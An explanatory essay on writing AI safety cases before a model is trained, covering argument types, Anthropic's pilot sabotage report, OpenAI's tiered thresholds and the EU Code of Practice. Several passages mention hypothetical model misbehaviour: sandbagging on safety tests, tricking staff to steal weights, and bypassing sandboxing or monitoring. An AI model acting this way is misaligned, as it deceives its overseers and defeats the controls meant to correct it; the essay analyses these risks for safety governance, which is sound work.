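# Preparing AI safety arguments before a model's abilities are known

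## What a safety case is and why one would be drafted before the model exists

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it. A reviewer then looks for flaws, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator relies on the result to decide whether the system goes ahead. The practice formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and has since spread to aviation, railways, offshore oil and cars.

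Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In most of their proposals, the developer writes the case once the model exists. A developer could instead agree with its reviewers on the argument before training begins, or agree on several alternative arguments and use test results to choose between them.

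### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. It fills in each part for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The objective is the requirement a model must meet to count as "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. These include access only through the developer's servers, an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff, and an allowance for improvement after release. The allowance covers a year of progress in prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), plus further training using about a tenth of the original computation. Once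 improvements use up the allowance, the developer must write a new case.

The evidence consists of test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses), expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, and a forecast of what later enhancements could add. The argument is the reasoning from this evidence to the conclusion that the developer has met the objective. In the sketch, the argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause harm on that scale.

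No test of a language model measures a probability of one in ten million, so a result such as "the model failed these tasks" is far from enough to show that the objective is met, and the argument has to supply the rest. Buhl and colleagues accept that early cases will use stand-in objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a different argument or stronger safeguards become necessary. The developer then also has to justify the threshold by explaining why a model below it is safe enough. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe.

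Many authors set out the same material as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a system, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. The following example is based on a threat described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The claim is that a model cannot break into its developer's servers and steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a more powerful system. The evidence is that the model failed to identify authentication weaknesses when testers gave it the relevant information, and failed again after they trained it on human demonstrations of the task. The argument is that anyone stealing the weights over the network must get past authentication, and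 that a model which cannot spot a weakness with help will not exploit one unaided.

The authentication exercise is a proxy task, which stands in for a dangerous real-world ability. The evidence might be sound and the claim still false, because the model could trick an employee into giving up a password. Safety engineers use the term defeater for a stated reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. Defeaters are easier to find when the argument is written down. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published cyber case for giving evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two, which leaves a reviewer to guess why the evidence should be enough.

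### Kinds of argument, and why developers change from one to another

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might make into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction on it and published its weights, just as a robber who is an infant could not steal the diamond. A control argument is that the model might do harm if left alone, but monitoring, isolation and other restrictions prevent it, as jail prevents the robber from stealing. A trustworthiness argument is that the model is able to cause harm but reliably behaves as intended, like a robber who does not steal. A deference argument relies on the word of a credible AI adviser, as one might rely on the word of the head of a security firm.

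Control arguments are a type of safeguards argument, in which the developer concedes that a model could help cause the harm but claims that the protections around it keep the risk down. The work is similar to that for an inability argument. In both, a red team looks for the best strategy open to a bad actor and tries to show that it fails. For a control argument, the red team attacks the model together with its protections.

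Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of these arguments as weak, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the abilities being tested for, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. They expect developers to move on to arguments based on control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

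The first of these moves can come well before anyone has shown a model to be dangerous, because the burden of proof is uneven. One success on a set of proxy tasks is good evidence that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or that it held back. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety, for instance by showing that a model fails even on much easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails only narrowly, scaffolding developed later might be enough for it to succeed.

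Something similar happened in 2025, when several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even without proof that the models gave such help, the companies could no longer rely on the argument that their models were incapable of it, so they needed safeguards they could defend.

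### Why a general-purpose model is hard to argue about beforehand

An engineer designing a bridge starts from the load it must carry. The drawings, the choice of steel and the safety argument all follow from that figure, and a load test at the end confirms what the engineer already expected. By contrast, the developer of a language model trains it on a low-level objective, typically predicting the next piece of text, and its capabilities, as Lee and colleagues put it, are "discovered after training rather than defined before it". The developer learns what the model can do by testing it, so a safety argument written earlier has to leave blanks for the results.

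The breadth of use adds to the difficulty, because a frontier model takes open-ended requests from a very large number of people. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually, and suggest that safety cases for more capable models may have to be limited to particular applications. A narrower scope would make an early draft easier to write but the product less useful.

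Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance rather than AI alignment, do not think any of this excuses waiting. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the final tests are one step among many. They complain that frontier AI developers have mostly finished the model first, then looked for problems and argued that it is safe to release because they found none. A safety case begun during design can still change the design. Buhl and colleagues give the example of filtering the training data, which a developer has to decide on before using it.

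### The reasons for drafting early

The most detailed public account of how long a safety case takes to write comes from a practice run at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its safety policy, the company has promised to write a full case about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) once a model crosses a certain capability threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote roughly such a case for Claude Opus 4, which had not crossed the threshold, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months, although the company had been working on cases of this type for more than two years.

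Most of the later months were spent asking people across the company who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. It took several attempts to arrange for METR, an independent evaluation nonprofit, to see enough to comment usefully. METR and an internal team both agreed that the risk was very low, but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

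Opus 4 came out in May 2025. The report's evidence cutoff was 20 August, and its final text is dated 26 October (Anthropic, 2025). If Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to either hold back a finished model for about five months or release it without the argument its policy required. Bowman expects later reports to go faster but still advises other developers to start very early.

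Safeguards take time to build. The ASL-3 protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 include classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, controls on the software staff can run, and systems that require two people to authorise access. Clymer and colleagues give their top mark for practicality to arguments that need no new research, but even those may take a company up to a year to implement. Rerunning a set of tests is quicker, so a developer that waits for a worrying result before it starts building safeguards will have a finished model before the safeguards are ready.

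By the time the results arrive, the developer has paid for the training and wants to release the model, so it may also be tempted to read a borderline score generously. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in the views of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that writing safety cases harms how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

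Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so outsiders can do little if the developer reads its results too generously. If the developer sets an acceptance criterion (the stated condition under which a risk counts as acceptable) before training, reviewers can compare the results with it. The developer can still rewrite the criterion afterwards, but the reviewers will notice. Anthropic's pilot had no such criterion, which is partly why Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report. They described the level of risk they found but didn't argue that it met a level set in advance.

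Settling parts of a safety case early can also be a mistake. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into hard standards where appropriate, but Feakins and colleagues object that this gives up the method's main advantage, that the argument can fit the particular system. The objection seems strong against settling the argument in advance but weaker against settling a criterion, because the reasons for thinking a model safe depend on how it turns out, while the tolerable level of risk does not.

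When a nuclear operator needs a safety case for its licence, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts, according to Buhl and colleagues. Expectations for AI are looser so far. Sixteen companies have promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", as quoted by Belfield (2025) in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, and this wording gives them a lot of discretion. Some company policies also contain if-then commitments, which tie stated protections to stated abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes that governments might eventually require a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe before it starts.

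### Sketching cases for models that do not exist

In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, concentrating on autonomy and loss of human control. Existing models lacked the abilities needed for the severe risks AISI had in mind, so safety cases covering those risks could rely on capability tests. AISI expected that much more capable models might need other arguments, and wanted to know what research those arguments would require. It recognised that progress might level off before the severe risks became possible, but decided to prepare for both outcomes because it was uncertain which would occur.

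AISI acknowledged that every known method for managing very capable systems depended on open scientific questions, so anyone writing a safety case at that point would have to assume the results of future experiments or the arrival of new methods. It still wanted detailed sketches, even if they included guesses, because reviewers can find holes in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one. However, a sketch full of guesses would apply to fewer systems.

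In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post from the Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues distinguish a sketch, which is a best guess at the argument for a particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument with gaps to fill in for each system. The work has since produced a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, a sketch of a control case, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The post concedes that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

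Anthropic had written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models, but Bowman says that working on an actual deployment changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". The team had expected to rely on three separate arguments: that the model is not capable of sabotage, does not intend it, and could not get away with it. None of the three was sufficient alone, and the team ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims across nine routes to catastrophe. Two or three of those routes turned out to depend on a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking.

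That makes it hard to fix the structure of an argument years ahead, but more modest preparation is still possible. A developer can examine its file permissions, alert systems and response times before it trains anything, because these are facts about the company.

A safety case drafted before the model exists cannot examine the model itself. To work around this, developers can prepare several templates and state in advance which evaluation results call for each. A template together with those results is called a branch. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met a cyber threshold the company had prepared, while Claude Mythos Preview, which did better on the same hacking test, met none because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It remains unclear whether developers can write branches for abilities that surprise even the people who trained the model,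 and what should happen to a finished model that fits no branch.

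## Turning if-then commitments into a branching safety argument

AI companies have already published if-then commitments, which provide rough material for the branches. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, the company will delay deployment or development until risk mitigations Y are in place. People who expect dangerous capabilities very soon and people who doubt they will ever come can both agree to this, because the doubters expect it to require little more than testing.

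An if-then commitment requires a developer to act if a model has capability X, but it includes no argument that the action is enough. It also doesn't cover models that lack X. Developers release those models on the assumption that they are safe, and a safety case has to justify that assumption too.

### Karnofsky's weapons example

Karnofsky uses the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A tripwire capability, or tripwire, is an ability that triggers a commitment. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

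If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined actor from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are necessary because users can jailbreak a model (talk it out of its refusals), and anyone who holds the weights can undo its refusal training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in Karnofsky's view probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

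The ideal test would be to ask people without expertise to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, but this is slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. A model that answers badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that answers well may still be far from the tripwire, because answering questions is much easier than guiding an amateur through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the mitigations become due when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

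Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the exact meaning of phrases in company thresholds, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", matters little while a model fails easy tests, because the model is then below the threshold on almost any reading. Once it passes them, the developer needs harder tests and has to decide what the phrase means. Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that someone could run within about a year. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed could still lack the tripwire capability, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out and should act as if the capability might well be there.

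These tests fit easily into a tree, though Karnofsky does not arrange them as one. If a model fails the easy tests, the developer can make an inability argument. A model that passes them takes the limit eval. If it fails that, the developer can still argue inability, but the margin is thinner and may already fall inside the buffer. If it passes, the developer has to argue from safeguards.

### Rewriting OpenAI's cybersecurity row

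OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, has a table of High and Critical thresholds, with responses, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was already rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the 2025 table is useful here mainly as a worked example.

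A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

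Checking the highest level first turns the row into a tree. Critical models go in the Critical branch, and models that are High but not Critical go in the High branch. The rest go in a branch for models below High, which has no entry in the table. Earlier versions of the framework had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI removed them because it didn't use them in carrying out the policy.

The claim for this lowest branch appears in the introduction instead, where OpenAI writes that its most advanced models so far, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This is a one-sentence inability argument about models that already existed. To turn it into a branch, OpenAI would have to make the same claim about each new model and support it with that model's results.

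Under the framework, the results would come from automated tests that OpenAI runs before deployment. OpenAI sets cutoff scores for these tests in advance, called indicative thresholds. If a model stays under them, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The unstated argument is that low scores show the model lacks High capability, and that a model without High capability cannot cause severe harm.

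Both steps need more support than the framework gives them. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test) as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the tests are meant to find an upper bound. A developer could get an upper bound by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would add, but the framework doesn't mention such a buffer. The second step fails if a model can be very dangerous without reaching the High threshold. Stein-Perlman thinks this is possible because the threshold concerns automating attacks, and a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can automate an attack.

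OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes the lowest branch harder to defend in another way. It has three cyber tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. The lowest tier includes models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods, and its examples include campaigns against several organisations. OpenAI can therefore claim only that the help a model below High gives attackers falls short of severe harm, not that the model is useless to them.

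The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document defines it as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An argument that a model could not cause the larger loss would therefore not rule out the smaller one, even though the capability thresholds are nearly the same.

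For a High model, OpenAI always requires security controls. It also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The High branch therefore splits again by how the company plans to use the model. Taken literally, these requirements call for no misalignment argument if OpenAI sells a model to the public but hardly uses it internally, although the company writes elsewhere that it considers both misuse and misalignment when it selects safeguards.

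The framework contains possible claims for both misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, OpenAI could argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would stop misuse before the harm grew too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it could argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch a harmful action, or that the model has no channel for doing damage. Another possible claim, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, is an inability claim inside the safeguards branch and needs its own test results.

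The High branch doesn't state how much risk may remain. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Stein-Perlman points out that this would be the right requirement for any dangerous capability at any level. A reviewer cannot tell from it whether one successful jailbreak in a thousand attempts is acceptable. OpenAI plans to choose a measure of effectiveness and a passing mark for each safeguard, but it will make those choices separately for each deployment.

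The table gives no safety argument for the Critical level. Instead, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this instruction would let work resume once the standard was written, even if OpenAI had not yet met it. The main text adds that a Critical system needs sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI would have to stop, write the standard, meet it, and argue that meeting it is enough. In the 2025 document, OpenAI had prepared only the first of these steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

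The table below separates what OpenAI wrote from what the rewriting adds.

| Result | Claim | In OpenAI's documents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | The model could not cause severe cyber harm even without safeguards | A statement about past models, and permission to take no further action | Applying the claim to each new model, and the two steps from low scores to safety |
| High | Safeguards hold the risk down | The required safeguards and a menu of possible claims | Separate branches for external release, large-scale internal use and smaller internal use |
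| Critical | None | An instruction to halt, and a general demand for sufficient safeguards | The order of steps from the halt to resuming work |
| Unclear | None | The option of further research, and a record of treating some unclear cases as crossings | A fixed rule sending every unclear result to the stricter branch |

### Checking the tree for gaps and conflicts

Reviewers can check a tree for faults before there is a model to test. They need to confirm that every possible result leads to a branch, that no result leads to two branches with different requirements, and that someone can observe each condition in time to act on it.

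The Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper research. The table's cyber row has no entry for a model awaiting that research, which could take weeks. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Making this practice a fixed rule would close the gap.

OpenAI also warns that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot show that a model has it. The condition for the High branch should therefore be "we cannot rule out High" rather than "the model is High". This barely weakens a safeguards argument, which already concedes that the model might be able to help cause harm. The same condition is more of a problem at the Critical level, where an uncertain result would halt development and leave the developer without an argument for restarting it.

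Different parts of a policy can set conflicting requirements for the same result. In the main table of OpenAI's policy, High cyber ability is enough to require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. A separate table lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether OpenAI requires the safeguards without that second ability. Two reviewers with the same test results could disagree about which argument was required.

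OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It may do so only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. Stein-Perlman approves of the provision, partly because OpenAI would have to share information supporting its claim to be safer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, calls it an escape hatch. Under the provision, the same High score can lead to full or weaker safeguards depending on what a competitor has done. The tree therefore has to include the competitor's conduct as a condition. Otherwise, reviewers will have approved a standard that can change even when the model has not.

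### Conditions that become visible too late

The LessWrong post is mainly about timing. Under OpenAI's definition, a model would count as Critical in self-improvement if it were "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It would also count if it brought about a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is one generation every four weeks.

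The critic takes "several months" to mean six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace equals 30 months of progress, which the post rounds to about three years. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI could produce six new model generations before the instruction to halt took effect.

This estimate assumes that progress jumps straight from the normal pace to five times that pace and stays there. If progress sped up gradually, more of it would accumulate before the six months began. If "several" meant three months, the figure would fall to 15 months of progress, which still leaves time for three generations. The critic prefers the twofold speed-up that Anthropic has used as a threshold, and six months at that pace would produce a year of progress.

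The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, does not give an earlier warning that would make the late indicator matter less. OpenAI describes no test for it, and waiting for a model to outdo the best human researchers already means waiting a long time.

It would also be hard to tell when the fivefold pace had begun. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. The critic cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch of how quickly pre-training becomes more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That threefold range alone is too narrow to obscure a fivefold speed-up, but recent leaps in capability have come from later stages of training, where measurement is less precise. The missing definition is hard to excuse because OpenAI's own rules require an ability to be measurable before it becomes a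 tracked category.

In September 2026 the company reported that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, according to Fortune (2026). This figure measures work done, but the threshold concerns how fast models improve. Three times the output could mean much less than three times the progress if the extra work is less useful or if experiments have to wait for computing power.

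As a replacement, the critic proposes a halt once a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed the threshold. The critic notes that in OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

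Outsiders could check this condition much more easily than the existing one. They would still need suitable tasks, and a task that takes a skilled person two months is slow to build and try out on people. If the developer and its reviewers want to rely on such a test, they have to start building it well before any model is likely to pass.

### Fifteen branches or 243 combinations

So far the tree covers one domain at a time, but a general-purpose model needs arguments for several. Suppose a developer tracks five risk domains, with three tiers in each. Separate trees would need 5 × 3 = 15 branches. But a trained model has a tier in every domain, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of tiers. A sixth domain would add three branches but raise the number of combinations to 729.

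A developer does not need 243 arguments if the argument in each domain holds regardless of the results in the others. It can then select one branch per domain and present the five arguments together. The developer proceeds with the model only if all five hold, and applies the strictest instruction to the whole model. For example, if the cyber result calls for a halt, the developer halts even if the model's biology score is weak.

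Separate branches are not enough when a result in one domain can falsify a premise in another. OpenAI gives the example of a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy, which might bypass sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. A biological safeguards argument that relied on monitoring would then fail, even if the model's biology score had not changed.

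Sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use, threatens the inability arguments in all five domains. OpenAI could respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

Even if the argument for each domain is sound, the combined risk can also be too high. Suppose the developer has promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from any cause below one in ten million. If it shows only that the chance in each of five domains is below that figure, the total could be almost five in ten million. The developer would have to divide the allowance among the domains, for instance by giving each a fifth.

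Even so, the developer doesn't need to cover all 243 combinations. If sandbagging is the only ability that affects every domain, each of the 15 branches needs one version for models that sandbag and one for models that don't, which makes 30. If the developer is worried about pairs of domains, it has to consider ten pairs with nine combinations of tiers each, or 90 in total. Reviewers could probably dismiss many of those quickly, since two low tiers will rarely create a new danger together.

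The shortcut works only for interactions someone has noticed, and shared weaknesses like the file-permissions problem in Anthropic's pilot are easy to miss. A developer should therefore write down, for each branch, what the argument assumes about the other domains and about shared systems such as monitoring. Reviewers can compare those assumptions across all 15 branches far more easily than they can read 243 complete arguments.

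### What reviewers can accept before training

Reviewers can approve the structure of the tree before the model exists. They can check that the branches cover every result, that the requirements do not conflict, and that each argument's conclusion would follow if its evidence turned out as described. They can also approve the thresholds, including the test scores that will count as a warning and the acceptable level of remaining risk.

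Developers and reviewers can also agree on test methods early. OpenAI says it tests models at their most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available, and in a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. A reviewer can decide in advance whether this setup fairly imitates a determined attacker. The best scaffolding will change while the model is in training, so the reviewer has to approve a way of choosing it rather than a particular piece of software.

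Before training, nobody has the model's test scores or knows how well testers will bring out its abilities, whether it will hold back, or how well its safeguards will withstand attack. Reviewers can therefore give only conditional approval at this stage. They agree that certain results would support a certain conclusion, but they can still reject the results or raise a defeater that nobody had thought of.

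The developer and its reviewers should also settle how far the developer may depart from the tree. OpenAI uses test scores to inform its decision about a threshold, but it also makes a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. This is sensible when a test proves faulty, but it also lets a company under pressure persuade itself to take a less strict branch. The developer and reviewers could agree beforehand that anyone who overrides the indicated branch must give written reasons, and that moving to a less strict one needs the reviewers' consent.

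Some of the evidence could arrive before training ends. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on the framework. If it follows the proposal, reviewers who had accepted a branching argument before training could check it against a partly trained model and ask for changes before the company used the remaining compute.

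## Setting risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance under the EU Code of Practice

Companies decide for themselves whether to publish if-then commitments and what to put in them. But a developer that signs the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must write down its risk tiers and acceptance criteria, justify them, and show them to a regulator. The code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out these duties. The European Commission published the chapter in July 2025.

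### Whom the chapter binds

The chapter covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In practice these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The chapter sets out one way to meet those obligations. Signing is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced that it would not sign, so it must comply with the Act another way.

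CSET describes the main benefit of signing the Code as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. But Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Act's obligations for these providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, require mitigations and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the Office's "first tool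 of choice", with the new powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### Defining the tiers

A provider starts by listing the systemic risks its model could pose. The list always includes four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The provider adds any others it finds under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights.

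Under Measure 4.1, the provider then defines risk tiers for each risk. The definitions must refer to the model's capabilities, and may also refer to its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) or to risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A provider may use another acceptance criterion only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones.

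The Code requires providers to define a tier that their models have not yet reached, so a company with three tiers whose model reaches the third has to write a fourth. A tree of prepared safety arguments built on these tiers would then need a new branch for the fourth, probably while the developer was still struggling with the branch for the third.

Providers must estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm, but "measurable" need not mean numerical. Samwald and colleagues accept a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore measure a model's abilities precisely, place it in a tier, and still describe the resulting risk in one word.

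The provider must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a decision about the overall risk but doesn't prescribe how to make it.

### The safety margin

When a provider checks a model against its acceptance criteria, it has to leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The safeguards may work less well than expected, because people get around them or switch them off.

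Suppose a company treats a score of 60 on a biology test as the start of a higher tier, and its new model scores 50. Better scaffolding added 8 points to the company's previous model after release, and outside testers got 5 more points out of that model than the company's own staff had. Adding both to the new model's score gives 63, so the company should place it in the higher tier. Now suppose the company's filters stopped 99% of harmful requests in testing, but it assumes they will stop 95% in use because attackers will find new jailbreaks. Under that assumption, 5% of harmful requests would get through instead of 1%, and the safeguards argument has to hold at that higher rate.

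The Code of Practice does not require this calculation. It asks only for a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", which the provider must detail in its report to the AI Office. A provider can defend a figure like 13 points if it has kept records of its past errors, but otherwise it will have to guess.

### What happens when a risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The rule therefore applies during training, although the provider must complete a full assessment only before release. Earlier in development, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute.

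If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, the provider must hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary. Before proceeding, it must also add safety or security mitigations, repeat the whole assessment, starting with the list of risks, and decide again whether the risks are acceptable.

The provider can repeat this loop as often as it likes, and it makes the decision itself each time. It must give the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the provider sends an interim version containing the justification without delay. A regulator might therefore first read the argument for a model on the day the public starts using it. Reviewers who had agreed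 to a branching argument before training would have seen most of the reasoning months earlier.

### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk it divides into tiers, the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. If its models have reached the second of three tiers for biological risk, it must estimate when one will reach the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but the provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

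The provider must also describe, at a high level, which mitigations it would need once a model reached each tier. Together, the two requirements give it a rough deadline for building the next set of safeguards. A very wide range of forecast dates would satisfy the wording but be little use as a deadline. The forecast also only has to cover the next tier up, so the provider need not estimate the chance that one model will jump two tiers.

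### Models like those already assessed

Samwald and colleagues require less of a provider whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

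The reference model has usually been through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. But a provider can also use a model released before July 2025, as long as it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. In that case, the new model is treated as safe by comparison with one that may never have had a safety argument of this kind. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

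### A biological risk under OpenAI's tiers

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the document it keeps for the EU. The framework's biological tiers show how the procedure would apply to one model.

Biological weapons are among the four specified risks, so OpenAI has to assess them. Its definition of systemic risk covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In one possible scenario, a person with some biology training uses the model to produce a known pathogen, releases it, and kills more than 50 people.

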